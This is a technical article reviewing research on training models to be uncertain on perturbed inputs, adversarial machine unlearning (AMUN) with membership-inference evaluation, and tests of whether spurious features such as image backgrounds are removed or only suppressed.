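The scores here are F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. BERT, a widely used language model, scored 88.0 on intact text, 54.2 without function words and 83.9 with shuffled sentences. People scored 28.1 without function words and 53.2 with shuffled sentences. With the question deleted, BERT scored 10.2 and people scored 0.1.

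The group fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They used a loss of the same form as RCAD's, with the damaged text in place of the distant picture. The model predicts the start and end of the answer among up to 384 positions, so its entropy is at most 2 × log 384, or 11.9. The table shows BERT's entropy on damaged SQuAD text after each kind of training.

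| Damage used in training | Intact text | No function words | No question | Shuffled words | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 3.43 | 7.03 | 3.53 | 1.43 |
| No function words | 1.37 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 10.48 | 1.41 |
| No question | 1.37 | 3.69 | 11.9 | 4.31 | 1.41 |
| Shuffled words | 1.37 | 11.87 | 7.43 | 11.9 | 1.41 |
| Shuffled sentences | 1.43 | 3.65 | 7.94 | 3.82 | 1.48 |
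| All four | 1.41 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 1.47 |

Low confidence carried over between some perturbations but not others. After training on inputs with the question deleted, entropy on inputs without function words was 3.69, barely above the original model's 3.43. Training on shuffled words raised it to 11.87, almost the maximum, possibly because shuffling words and deleting function words both produce ungrammatical text, so training a model to have low confidence on one also lowers its confidence on the other. A missing question is a different signal and requires separate training.

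RoBERTa showed a similar pattern, but low confidence also carried over more from shuffled sentences to shuffled words than the reverse. Training on shuffled sentences raised its entropy on shuffled words to the maximum, while training on shuffled words raised its entropy on shuffled sentences only from 1.45 to 2.38.

BERT's confidence on shuffled sentences never fell, even when it was trained on them. Shinoda and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ by the F1 score on intact SQuAD text, and the resulting value, 0.01, was too small to raise the entropy. Across different values of λ, BERT's scores on intact and shuffled passages rose and fell together, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish them. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the cause is BERT's original training, in which it had to judge whether one sentence followed another.

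As with the attacked pictures, the model could often still find the answer when its confidence was low. After training on all four kinds of damage, BERT's entropy on inputs without function words was at its maximum to the precision reported, so its probabilities were nearly even over all positions. Yet its most likely answer scored 31.1, slightly above the human score of 28.1. The cues that led BERT to the answer were still affecting which position it ranked highest.

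### Accuracy on other question sets

Shinoda and colleagues then tested the models on intact questions from five other datasets, whose passages come from sources such as news articles and web searches. If the training had taught the models to read more like people do, their scores on these datasets should have risen. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over three runs.

| Damage used in training | SearchQA | HotpotQA | NaturalQuestions | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
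|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| No function words | 26.8 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| No question | 31.5 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Shuffled words | 23.6 | 66.7 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Shuffled sentences | 28.6 | 66.2 | 17.5 | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| All four | 14.4 | 66.5 | 25.3 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

No training condition produced a clear improvement. The largest gain, 0.8 points on SearchQA, was smaller than the variation between runs. But training on shuffled sentences reduced the NaturalQuestions score from 61.8 to 17.5, and training on all four kinds of damage halved the SearchQA score. BERT's scores changed much less, with the largest drop from 59.1 to 56.2 on NaturalQuestions.

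The models also failed to improve on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage. Across both models and both versions of the test, the penalty changed scores by −1.2 to +0.1 points. Scores on intact SQuAD questions hardly moved. RoBERTa scored 91.2 without the penalty and 91.3 with it applied to all four kinds of damage, so testing only on SQuAD would not have revealed the losses elsewhere.

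Shinoda and colleagues measured a model's use of a feature by how much the probability of the model's answer drops when the feature is removed. The penalty increases this drop, so they had expected it to help by making the models rely more on grammar and word order. But a model can increase the drop just by recognising damaged text and spreading out its probabilities, without processing intact text any differently.

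The group explains the failure by arguing that damaged text is unnatural and doesn't occur in real datasets, so behaviour on it need not affect behaviour on natural text. That explains why scores didn't improve, but not why some collapsed. They may have collapsed because RoBERTa treated unfamiliar passages as damaged. After training on shuffled sentences, it scored 17.0 on shuffled SQuAD passages and 17.5 on intact NaturalQuestions passages. After training on all four kinds of damage, it scored 34.8 and 25.3. If RoBERTa did treat unfamiliar passages as damaged, its entropy on NaturalQuestions should be close to the maximum, but the group reports entropy only for SQuAD.

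This is the most worrying result in the experiments for someone who wants to use such a penalty. Low confidence can spread to inputs the model used to get right, and testing on held-out data from the original source won't reveal it.

### What the perturbation leaves behind

Image models have done better with a very similar penalty. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches and process them as a sequence. They shuffled the patches, rotated each one separately, or covered the centre of the picture with patches from its edge. People mostly couldn't recognise the resulting pictures, but the networks often could, with high confidence.

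The group then checked whether the features that survive shuffling are reliable. They trained a network only on shuffled pictures with the original labels and tested it on intact ones. It reached 79.1% on ImageNet, only 5 points less than a network trained on intact pictures. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, it lost 17 points. The surviving features therefore predict labels well on familiar data but generalize poorly.

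Next, they trained networks on intact pictures as usual and added a loss that trains them to give every label equal probability on the altered pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent for a network with 16-pixel patches when the altered pictures had rotated patches.

| Test pictures | Standard training | With the even-split loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen because models misclassify them) | 6.7 | 7.0 |
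| ImageNet-C (corrupted pictures) | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 20.3 | 21.4 |

The gains are small and the published table has no error bars, but a network with larger patches improved by similar amounts on the ordinary, corrupted and artistic pictures. Qin and colleagues report consistent improvements in more than 20 settings. So training for low confidence can improve accuracy on natural data from other sources, though the text experiments alone might suggest otherwise.

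Low confidence may not be essential even here. The group also tried a loss that pushes the prediction for the altered picture away from the prediction for the original, without specifying what the new prediction should be. This loss did better than the even-split loss for the network with larger patches and worse for the one with smaller patches.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from what each perturbation leaves in the input. Training a model to be unsure about an altered input discourages it from relying on whatever the alteration left intact. In Qin's pictures, the alteration left local textures, which fail on new kinds of picture, so relying on them less should help. Shuffling the sentences of a passage leaves every sentence intact, including the one with the answer. People could still answer over half of those questions, judging by their F1 score of 53.2. Training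 RoBERTa to be unsure about shuffled passages taught it to rely less on the sentence that answers the question, which it needs on every dataset.

This also lets us judge a perturbation before training, by checking whether it destroys the wanted feature and leaves the unwanted one in place. For the bird classifier, covering the bird would do this. Shuffling patches would too, if it breaks up the bird's shape but leaves recognisable pieces of water. Low confidence on such pictures would mean that water alone no longer makes the model confident.

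RCAD's perturbation follows the gradient, so nobody chooses which features survive it. In the earlier shortcut example, the step had the favourable effect of erasing the bird and leaving the water almost unchanged. A step that is too short leaves the bird in place, much as shuffling the sentences leaves the answer intact.

The penalty's effect could also depend on when in training it is applied. Shinoda's group applied it for only two passes through SQuAD, to models that had already learnt most of what they knew about language. Recognising damaged text may have been the easiest way for those models to reduce the penalty. In the ImageNet experiments, Qin's group applied it during both initial training and fine-tuning. But they also report gains on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures from using it in fine-tuning alone, so a late start doesn't rule out a benefit.

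An RCAD model may merely have learnt to recognise heavily distorted pictures. This could be tested, as Shinoda and colleagues tested BERT, by comparing the model's entropy on pictures moved along the gradient with its entropy on pictures with shuffled patches, heavy noise or a covered object. Setlur and colleagues report accuracy on corrupted pictures but do not compare entropies in this way. It would also be worth checking that entropy stays low on intact pictures from other sources, since RoBERTa may have failed on intact inputs from other sources.

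### Newer methods tested on the exceptions

Neither low confidence under attack nor accuracy on blurred photographs shows how a model will label a natural, unperturbed picture of a landbird over water, where the background is unusual for the bird. Some newer methods report results on such exceptions, though they don't work by lowering confidence.

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) penalizes features with inconsistent attributions, which it treats as a sign of a spurious correlation. Attributions estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to the prediction. The paper reports higher accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds and in a hair-colour task on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with little or no loss in overall accuracy.

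*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* proposes training on plausible counterfactuals instead of adversarial perturbations. These are inputs altered so that a model assigns them a different label, but they still look like realistic data. The paper reports that this reduces reliance on spurious correlations without labels that mark the exceptions. Keeping the inputs realistic avoids the problem that Shinoda's group blamed for their failure, but it requires estimating which inputs are realistic, and the paper leaves higher-dimensional data to future work.

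## Using adversarial examples to make a model forget particular training examples

Suppose a photographer withdraws permission for 200 pictures after a company has trained its bird classifier on them. Those pictures are the forget set, and the company wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on them.

Retraining without the forget set would make the model forget those examples, but every request would require a full training run. Most methods instead adjust the existing weights and aim for a model that behaves like the retrained one. If the forgotten pictures are a random sample, the retrained model should treat them like any other pictures it has never seen.

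Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, retrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without a random tenth of the training pictures. The retrained networks correctly classified 94.5% of the left-out pictures, 94.3% of the test pictures and all of the pictures they had trained on. They were much more confident on the pictures they had trained on than on the left-out pictures, where their confidence followed the same distribution as on the test pictures.

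Some earlier methods train the model to mislabel the pictures it should forget, or directly raise its loss on them. Both push the model towards mistakes that a model retrained without those pictures wouldn't make. Because the pictures resemble the remaining ones, the mistakes tend to spread to the remaining ones too, so these methods need small learning rates and early stopping.

### How AMUN works

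AMUN, short for Adversarial Machine UNlearning, lowers the model's confidence on the forgotten pictures without giving them wrong labels. For each forgotten picture x with label y, the procedure is:

1. Set a small distance ε and take 50 small gradient steps to look for a picture within that distance that the model mislabels.
2. If the search fails, double ε and repeat until it finds such a picture, x′, which the model gives a wrong label y′.
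3. Add x′ to the fine-tuning data with the wrong label y′.

The program then fine-tunes the model for ten epochs on the remaining pictures, the forgotten pictures with their correct labels, and the adversarial examples with their wrong labels. If the remaining pictures are no longer available, it uses only the other two groups.

It may seem odd to go on training with the pictures the model should forget. They are there because x and x′ look almost the same but have different labels, so the model can be certain of both only if its output changes steeply between them. With two possible labels, let s be the model's score for the correct label at x (its log-odds), and suppose the score can fall by at most D between x and x′. The smallest possible total loss on the two pictures is then the minimum of

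log(1 + e^(−s)) + log(1 + e^(s−D))

which occurs at s = D/2. If D = 4, the probability of the correct label at x is 0.88. If D = 10, it is 0.993. A nearby adversarial example, which leaves less room for the score to change, therefore lowers confidence more than a distant one.

The model already predicts y′ at x′, so training on this label contradicts little of what it has learnt. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's group found that a network stayed fairly accurate on test images even after fine-tuning on only these mislabelled examples. Relabelling experiments by Ilyas's group suggest that this happens because the perturbations contain real features of the class they push the model towards.

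### How AMUN differs from RCAD

Both methods use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. AMUN uses it to search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, while RCAD takes a long step whether or not the label changes.

RCAD and AMUN also lower the model's confidence on different pictures. RCAD trains the model towards equal probabilities for all labels on the perturbed picture. AMUN makes the model more certain of a wrong label on that picture, and its confidence drops on the original instead.

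AMUN perturbs only the pictures in the forget set, and only slightly, so that the model changes mainly around those pictures. RCAD perturbs every training picture to change which features the model uses in general. It has no forget set, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues say it isn't an unlearning method, although the title of Setlur's paper includes the word "unlearning".

### Forgetting a tenth of CIFAR-10

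A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular example was in a model's training set, often from how confident the model is about it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's group used a recent attack called RMIA, for which they trained 128 extra networks so that each picture was in the training data of exactly half of them. They report the attack's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is how often it rates a random forgotten picture as more likely to be a training example than a random test picture. Random guessing would score 50%. The attack scored 64.2% on pictures that a retrained network had trained on, so it would score only about 64% even against a model that had forgotten nothing.

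The table shows the results in percent. The average gap is the mean absolute difference from retraining across the other four columns. SalUn is a version of the random-label method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

| Method | Accuracy, forgotten | Accuracy, remaining | Accuracy, test | Membership AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 50.0 | 0 |
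| *With the remaining pictures* | | | | | |
| Further training on them | 95.2 | 96.6 | 92.2 | 52.1 | 2.1 |
| Random labels | 95.5 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 51.3 | 1.7 |
| Raising the loss | 98.9 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 61.0 | 4.3 |
| SalUn | 96.3 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 50.9 | 1.4 |
| AMUN | 95.5 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 50.2 | 0.6 |
| *With the forget set only* | | | | | |
| Random labels | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 61.9 | 4.3 |
| Raising the loss | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 49.8 | 68.5 |
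| SalUn | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 61.1 | 4.1 |
| AMUN | 94.3 | 97.5 | 91.7 | 52.2 | 1.9 |

AMUN came closest to retraining in both settings. With the remaining pictures available, the attack did no better than guessing, and AMUN's test accuracy was 0.9 points below that of retraining. Without them, its test accuracy was 2.7 points lower and the attack did slightly better than guessing. In this setting, random labels and SalUn seem to have made the model forget almost nothing, perhaps because any stronger version of them would have ruined it.

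The figures average 27 runs, from three original networks, three forget sets and three repetitions. When the group removed half of the training pictures instead of a tenth, AMUN's average gap was 0.3 when it used the remaining pictures and 2.5 when it didn't. The group also tested five successive requests, each to forget 2% of the data, and AMUN did better than the other methods after every request. Finding new adversarial examples before each request worked slightly better than finding them all at the start.

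AMUN also worked on networks with a cap on how fast their output can change, where the attack scored 49.6% with only the forget set available. But little can be learned from these networks about their training data anyway. Even for pictures in the training set, the attack scored only 54.1% after retraining. Results were less consistent on adversarially trained networks, where the attack scored 47.2% when the remaining pictures were available and 54.6% when they weren't.

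### Replacing the adversarial examples

To find out whether the adversarial examples themselves matter, the group replaced them with four alternatives:

- the original picture with the adversarial label y′
- the original picture with some other wrong label
- the adversarial picture with some other wrong label
- a random picture at the same distance from the original, with the label y′

Test accuracy fell more with these alternatives, especially without the remaining pictures, so AMUN needs both the right picture and the right label to preserve accuracy.

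The last alternative resembles the random-direction control that Setlur and colleagues didn't report for RCAD. However, a small step in a random direction usually doesn't change the model's answer, so the label y′ differs from that answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of the direction from that of the mismatched label. It also measured only test accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the alternatives would have made the model forget less.

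Two other experiments did measure forgetting. One used a weaker, faster attack, which found adversarial examples much further from the originals. The other used adversarial examples made for separately trained networks of the same design. The table gives the results, in percent, for forgetting a tenth of the data.

| Adversarial examples | Test accuracy, all data | AUC, all data | Test accuracy, forget set only | AUC, forget set only |
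|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AMUN | 93.5 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 52.2 |
| Weaker attack | 93.9 | 50.6 | 92.1 | 56.6 |
| From other networks | 92.6 | 48.7 | 90.6 | 48.3 |

When only the forget set was available, the weaker attack left the forgotten pictures much easier to identify. This fits the two-label calculation above, in which a distant adversarial example lets the model stay confident at both points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues give a similar explanation.

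Examples from other networks lowered accuracy, probably because the model being changed doesn't always give them the same wrong label. The paper says they outperform all earlier methods when only the forget set is available. This is true for forgetting a tenth of the data, but for forgetting half, their average gap was 6.7, compared with 4.3 for random labels.

### A bound on the distance from retraining

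The group also proves a bound for a model that has to forget one example. Let θₒ be the original weights, θᵤ the retrained weights and θ′ the weights after one AMUN step with learning rate 1/β. Let δ be the distance between x and x′, and let L limit how fast the loss changes with the input. Then

‖θ′ − θᵤ‖² ≤ ‖θₒ − θᵤ‖² + (2/β)(Lδ − C)

C = ℓₒ(x′, y) + ℓ′(x′, y′) − ℓᵤ(x, y) − ℓᵤ(x′, y′)

where ℓₒ, ℓ′ and ℓᵤ are the losses of the original, updated and retrained models. The bound is tighter when the adversarial example is close to the original, when it fools the original model strongly and when it also fools the retrained model. It favours stopping early too, because further fine-tuning lowers ℓ′(x′, y′).

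The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which isn't true of neural networks, and that the original and retrained models fit their training data almost perfectly. Even under these assumptions, the bound guarantees that the step brought the model closer to the retrained model only if C exceeds Lδ. By the inequalities in the proof, this requires the retrained model to have a lower total loss on x and x′ than the model that has just trained on them. This can happen after a single step, but the theorem doesn't establish how often. The bound is useful for choosing adversarial examples, but the evidence that AMUN works comes from the experiments.

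### Noisy copies of forgotten pictures

A model could match a retrained one on the forgotten pictures themselves and still recognise slightly altered copies too well. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge. For a forgotten picture x with label y, they define it as

r(x, y) = P[m(x′) = y] / P[a(x′) = y]

where m is the unlearned model, a is a retrained model and x′ is a random, slightly perturbed copy of x. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the copies more often than the retrained one. In most tests, the group estimated it by adding random noise to each picture 100 times.

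They tested eleven existing unlearning methods, but not AMUN. Their forget set was also different. On CIFAR-10, they removed half of the aeroplane pictures from the training set, so the retrained model had fewer aeroplanes to learn from. These differences make it hard to predict AMUN's result from theirs. The test would be informative because AMUN changes the model along one carefully chosen direction from each picture, while random noise mostly moves in other directions.

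On a small dataset with 100 forgotten pictures, a method based on a linear approximation of the network scored close to a retrained model on the usual accuracy and membership measures. But the ratio was above 1 for 11% of the forgotten pictures at a noise level of 0.013 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and for 48% at 0.031. At the higher level, the method's model misclassified 21% of the noisy copies, compared with 31% for the retrained model, a difference the usual measures did not detect.

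For the full CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues report results for noisy gradient descent, which trains further on the remaining pictures and adds random noise to the updates. The ratio was above 1 for 7–9% of forgotten pictures at all but the lowest noise levels. These percentages are harder to interpret because models produced by this method usually classified noisy copies correctly far less often than retrained models did. The table shows the percentage of forgotten pictures that each model misclassified.

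| Noise level | Original model | Retrained | Noisy gradient descent | RURK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.0125 | 0.6 | 14.8 | 50.1 | 23.3 |
| 0.0314 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 90.9 | 61.9 |

Some ratios above 1 would also occur by chance. Hsu's group gives retraining a residual knowledge of exactly 1 because they compare the retrained model with itself. A second model retrained with a different random seed would correctly classify some noisy pictures that the first one doesn't. Without a comparison between two retrained models, it isn't clear how many of the 7–9% reflect memorisation rather than chance.

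The group also argues that disagreement on perturbed inputs is inevitable, even for methods with a formal guarantee. Under this guarantee, the probability of any outcome after unlearning differs from its probability after retraining by at most a factor of e^ε plus a small amount δ. They prove a minimum probability of disagreement, but this minimum can't exceed 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 0.00003, so disagreement could still be very rare. The theorem also assumes that the unlearned and retrained models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

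They propose RURK, the last column in the table, as a remedy. It fine-tunes the model to lower its loss on the remaining pictures and raise its loss on the forgotten pictures and noisy copies of them. On CIFAR-10, its average gap from retraining was 2.65 points, slightly better than the 2.71 for a similar method that doesn't use noisy copies. But a model treated with RURK took more than 30 epochs to relearn the forgotten pictures, compared with one epoch for the similar method and about 17 for a retrained model.

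RURK reduces residual knowledge, but by too much. At the highest noise level, it misclassified 62% of the forgotten pictures, compared with 27% for retraining. On CIFAR-10, at every noise level, its predictions for noisy copies agreed with the retrained model's less often than the original model's predictions did. Someone who tested the model with noisy pictures might therefore notice that it does unusually badly on a particular set of aeroplanes.

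### The correct label as second choice

Many studies count a picture as forgotten if the model misclassifies it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, object that the correct label may still be a close second. For example, a model that gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog" misclassifies it, but still rates "dog" far above every label except "cat".

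They detect this with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible labels. The program takes 2,000 pictures the model hasn't seen and finds the probability threshold that the correct label exceeds in 95% of them. The prediction set for a new picture contains every label above that threshold. They call it fake forgetting when the model misclassifies a forgotten picture but the correct label is still in the set.

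The table shows their results for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Coverage is the percentage of all forgotten pictures whose prediction set contains the correct label.

| Method | Misclassified | Correct label still in the set | Share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 431 | 132 | 30.6% | 94.1% |
| Further training on the remaining pictures | 192 | 112 | 58.3% | 99.4% |
| Random labels | 380 | 173 | 45.5% | 97.0% |

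The retrained model misclassifies 8.6% of the forgotten pictures, and its prediction sets miss the correct label for about 5.9%. In the remaining 2.7%, the model is wrong but the set contains the correct label. These cases make up about 31% of its mistakes on the forgotten pictures. That share results from the design of the test, not from memory, because the model never trained on these pictures. When the group removed half of the data, the share rose to 57.3%.

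Shi and colleagues say they are showing only that the misclassification rate is unreliable, not that retraining produces fake forgetting. But their result also means that finding the correct label in the set isn't by itself evidence of memory. Higher coverage than retraining gives is better evidence. Coverage is 99.4% after further training and 94.1% after retraining, which suggests that the further-trained model still treats the forgotten pictures as familiar.

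The group proposes to measure forgetting by dividing coverage by the average number of labels in the set. This ratio can hide fake forgetting, because a method with too much coverage and too many labels per set can get the same ratio as retraining. SalUn's ratio of 0.872 is the closest to retraining's 0.864, and the paper concludes that SalUn deals well with fake forgetting. Yet its sets contain the correct label for 98.7% of the forgotten pictures, well above the 94.1% for retraining. Reporting coverage and average set size separately would be more informative.

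Their remedy adds a loss that lowers the probability of the correct label on forgotten pictures until that label falls out of the prediction set. When they added this loss to further training on the remaining pictures, the gap between the model's misclassification rate and a retrained model's fell from 4.8 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and from 7.8 to 0.9 on Tiny ImageNet. The strength of the loss has to be chosen carefully, because a retrained model keeps the correct label in the set for most of the forgotten pictures. They tested twelve methods, including retraining, but not AMUN.

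### Judging forgetting by confidence

Low confidence on the forgotten pictures can mean that the whole model is broken. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's group raised the loss with only the forget set available, the model classified about 5% of all pictures correctly, which is worse than guessing at random among ten labels. Its membership score was 49.8%, almost the same as a retrained model's, because there were no differences left for the attack to detect.

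The model's confidence can also fall too far on only the forgotten pictures. When AMUN used adversarial examples from other networks, its membership score fell to about 48%, so the forgotten pictures looked slightly less like training data than pictures the model had never seen. An attacker who knew this could reverse the guess and identify some of the deleted pictures.

A good membership score is also weaker evidence for AMUN than for a method that doesn't target confidence, because the attack relies on the model's confidence in the forgotten pictures and AMUN's training lowers that confidence. A good score means that this attack fails, which is valuable for privacy, but the model's internal representations may still contain traces of the pictures. The score is also an average over thousands of pictures, so a few could remain easy to identify, possibly including some of the 200 that the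 photographer cares about.

A company that can't afford to retrain can still compare how the model behaves on the forgotten pictures and on unseen pictures of the same kind. The model's confidence should follow the same distribution on both, and adding the same amount of noise to both should lower accuracy equally. Prediction sets should contain the correct label about equally often for both. A clear difference in either direction would be evidence that the model still treats the forgotten pictures differently from unseen ones.

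## Testing whether a feature was removed or only suppressed

Suppose someone edits a bird classifier, with RCAD or another method, to stop it relying on backgrounds. Saying the model has "unlearned" the background could mean that it has low confidence on perturbed pictures, that it relies less on the background in natural pictures, or, most strongly, that information about the background can no longer be read from the model or easily restored.

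Entropy on the perturbed pictures bears only on the weakest of these claims. To check the others, the owner can run four tests in this order:

1. Measure accuracy on natural pictures where the background contradicts the label, separately for each combination of bird and background.
2. Change only the background of a picture and see whether the prediction changes.
3. Try to read the background from the model's internal activations, and retrain only its last layer.
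4. Retrain the model briefly and see how quickly the old behaviour returns.

The first two tests use only the model's predictions to show whether it relies less on the background. The last two require access to its weights, and show whether information about the background is still available inside the model. All four require the original model for comparison. It also helps to have a reference model whose training never rewarded using the background, such as one trained on pictures in which birds and backgrounds are unrelated.

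### Accuracy on the exceptions

Suppose a classifier is 96% accurate on pictures where the background agrees with the label and 62% accurate where it doesn't. If the background and label agree in 95% of pictures, overall accuracy is 94.3%. An edit that changed the two accuracies to 95% and 85% would remove more than half of the errors on pictures where the background and label disagree, but would raise overall accuracy only to 94.5%.

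Pooling the exceptions can also mislead. In the Waterbirds training data, the two groups of exceptions have 184 and 56 pictures. Suppose that, on a test set with the same proportions, a model is 60% accurate on the larger group and 70% on the smaller. An edit that merely made the model favour the larger group's label might change these to 90% and 40%. Accuracy on the pooled exceptions would rise from 62% to 78%, while worst-group accuracy would fall from 60% to 40%.

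A realistic target for an edit on Waterbirds is about 92% worst-group accuracy, since some birds are hard to recognise against any background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* describes a ResNet-50 whose worst-group accuracy was 73.8% after training on a version of the dataset in which background and label agreed 95% of the time. The same network reached 91.9% when trained with backgrounds unrelated to the labels.

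Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, turn this comparison into a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

Here A is the model's accuracy on the exceptions, and A* is the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the unwanted feature. With the worst-group figures above, the score is 0.20. To estimate A*, Kumar and colleagues train a classifier on examples that all have the same value of the feature, such as only pictures with land backgrounds. In an artificial text task where they could also change the feature directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with how much the model's predictions changed when they did so. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a model that is more accurate than the classifier that doesn't use the feature also gets a positive score, so both accuracies should be reported with the score.

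Accuracy on the exceptions can also rise just because the model gets better at recognizing birds. Small groups make the figures imprecise. With 100 exceptions, a measured accuracy of 62% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The owner also needs separate exceptions for choosing settings and for the final test, since a model tends to score better on the pictures used to tune it.

### Changing only the background

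A more direct test of reliance keeps the bird, replaces the background and compares the predictions. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call a model invariant to a feature if changing the feature doesn't raise its average loss:

L(f(D)) = Eₐ[L(f(D with the feature set to a))]

D is the set of test pictures, and Eₐ averages over the values the feature can take. Changes can cancel out in this average when a new background helps the model on some pictures and misleads it on others, so it helps to also count how many predictions change.

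Lubana and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether ordinary fine-tuning removes reliance on a spurious feature. They added a 3 × 3 pixel box to some CIFAR-10 training images, in a position that depended on the label, so a network could predict the label from the box's position alone. After training a ResNet-18 with boxes in 60% of its images, they fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes.

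They tested the resulting model on pictures with no box, with the usual box, and with a box in a random position. In a fourth set, they replaced the object but kept the box that went with the original label, and counted how often the model still gave that label. A model that ignored the box would give that label about 10% of the time. The table gives the results in percent.

| Further training | No box | Usual box | Random box | Object replaced, box kept |
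|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| All layers, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still relied on the box. Its accuracy was about 76% on pictures without boxes, but a box in the wrong place reduced it to 24% or less. Someone who tested only on pictures without boxes might therefore conclude that the box no longer mattered. The fine-tuning pictures contained no boxes, so nothing in the loss discouraged the model from following one.

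In another experiment, models ignored the box after 100 epochs of fine-tuning with a large initial learning rate, but generally not with a small or medium one. Lubana and colleagues warn that large rates probably distort the useful features too, so that fine-tuning needs about as much data as training from scratch. Small rates did work when the box had matched the label in every original training picture, because the network had learnt nothing about the objects that it could reuse and had to learn a new way of classifying them.

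The group relates these results to the loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_original + t · θ_fine-tuned

With small and medium rates, the loss on pictures with boxes usually stayed low along this whole line, and the two models responded similarly to the box. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if the loss rises along the line between two models, even after accounting for differences in the order of their hidden units, the models use different features or combine them differently. They show this mathematically only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Two models can also use different features and still have a low loss along the line.

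Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the last row of the table, builds on this idea. It adds one loss that raises the model's error at weights between the old and new ones, and another that makes the average internal representations of each class similar with and without the box. This worked well on CIFAR-10, where adding or moving the box changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. The CIFAR-100 results don't support the paper's claim that the resulting representations are completely invariant to the feature. When 90% of the original training pictures had boxes, the fine-tuned model was 28.5% accurate without a box and 72.9% accurate with one. It also predicted the class indicated by the box in 46% of pictures with a replaced object, compared with 1% for guessing.

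For the bird classifier, the replacement should be a real background of the other kind. Deleting the background can hide the problem, just as deleting the box did. A model trained only on Waterbirds pictures with matching backgrounds was just 38.4% accurate on the worst group, but its worst-group accuracy was 94% when it was tested on plain grey backgrounds.

An empty region can also influence the prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* points this out for pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. Blacking out the digit could suggest a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

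Cutting out a bird and pasting it elsewhere can leave unnatural edges or lighting, which may affect the model's predictions. To measure this effect, the owner can also paste the bird onto a different background of the same kind. If accuracy falls further when the background switches between water and land, the extra drop is better evidence that the model relies on the background.

### Retraining the last layer

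Retraining only the last layer shows how much a model's behaviour can change while its internal representation stays the same.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* presents deep feature reweighting, which takes a network trained in the standard way and replaces its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset where all combinations of label and background are equally common. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that reduces its reliance on unhelpful features. In the main experiments, its weights are averaged over training runs on ten balanced subsets.

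On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average reflects how common each group is in the training data, so using the background raises it. On a hair-colour task where gender is the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The network had therefore learnt good features of the birds, but its original last layer gave too much weight to the background. Putting that layer back would restore the original predictions exactly, so editing only the last layer suppresses the background feature without removing it, however well the edited network performs on the exceptions.

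Last-layer retraining did much worse in the box experiment, where the model still followed the box in 57% of pictures with a replaced object. A likely reason is that the experiment retrained the layer on pictures without boxes, so following a box never led to a mistake. In deep feature reweighting, a last layer that relies on the background makes mistakes on the exceptions, and training corrects it. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that on medical data, deep feature reweighting can improve worst-group accuracy while the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

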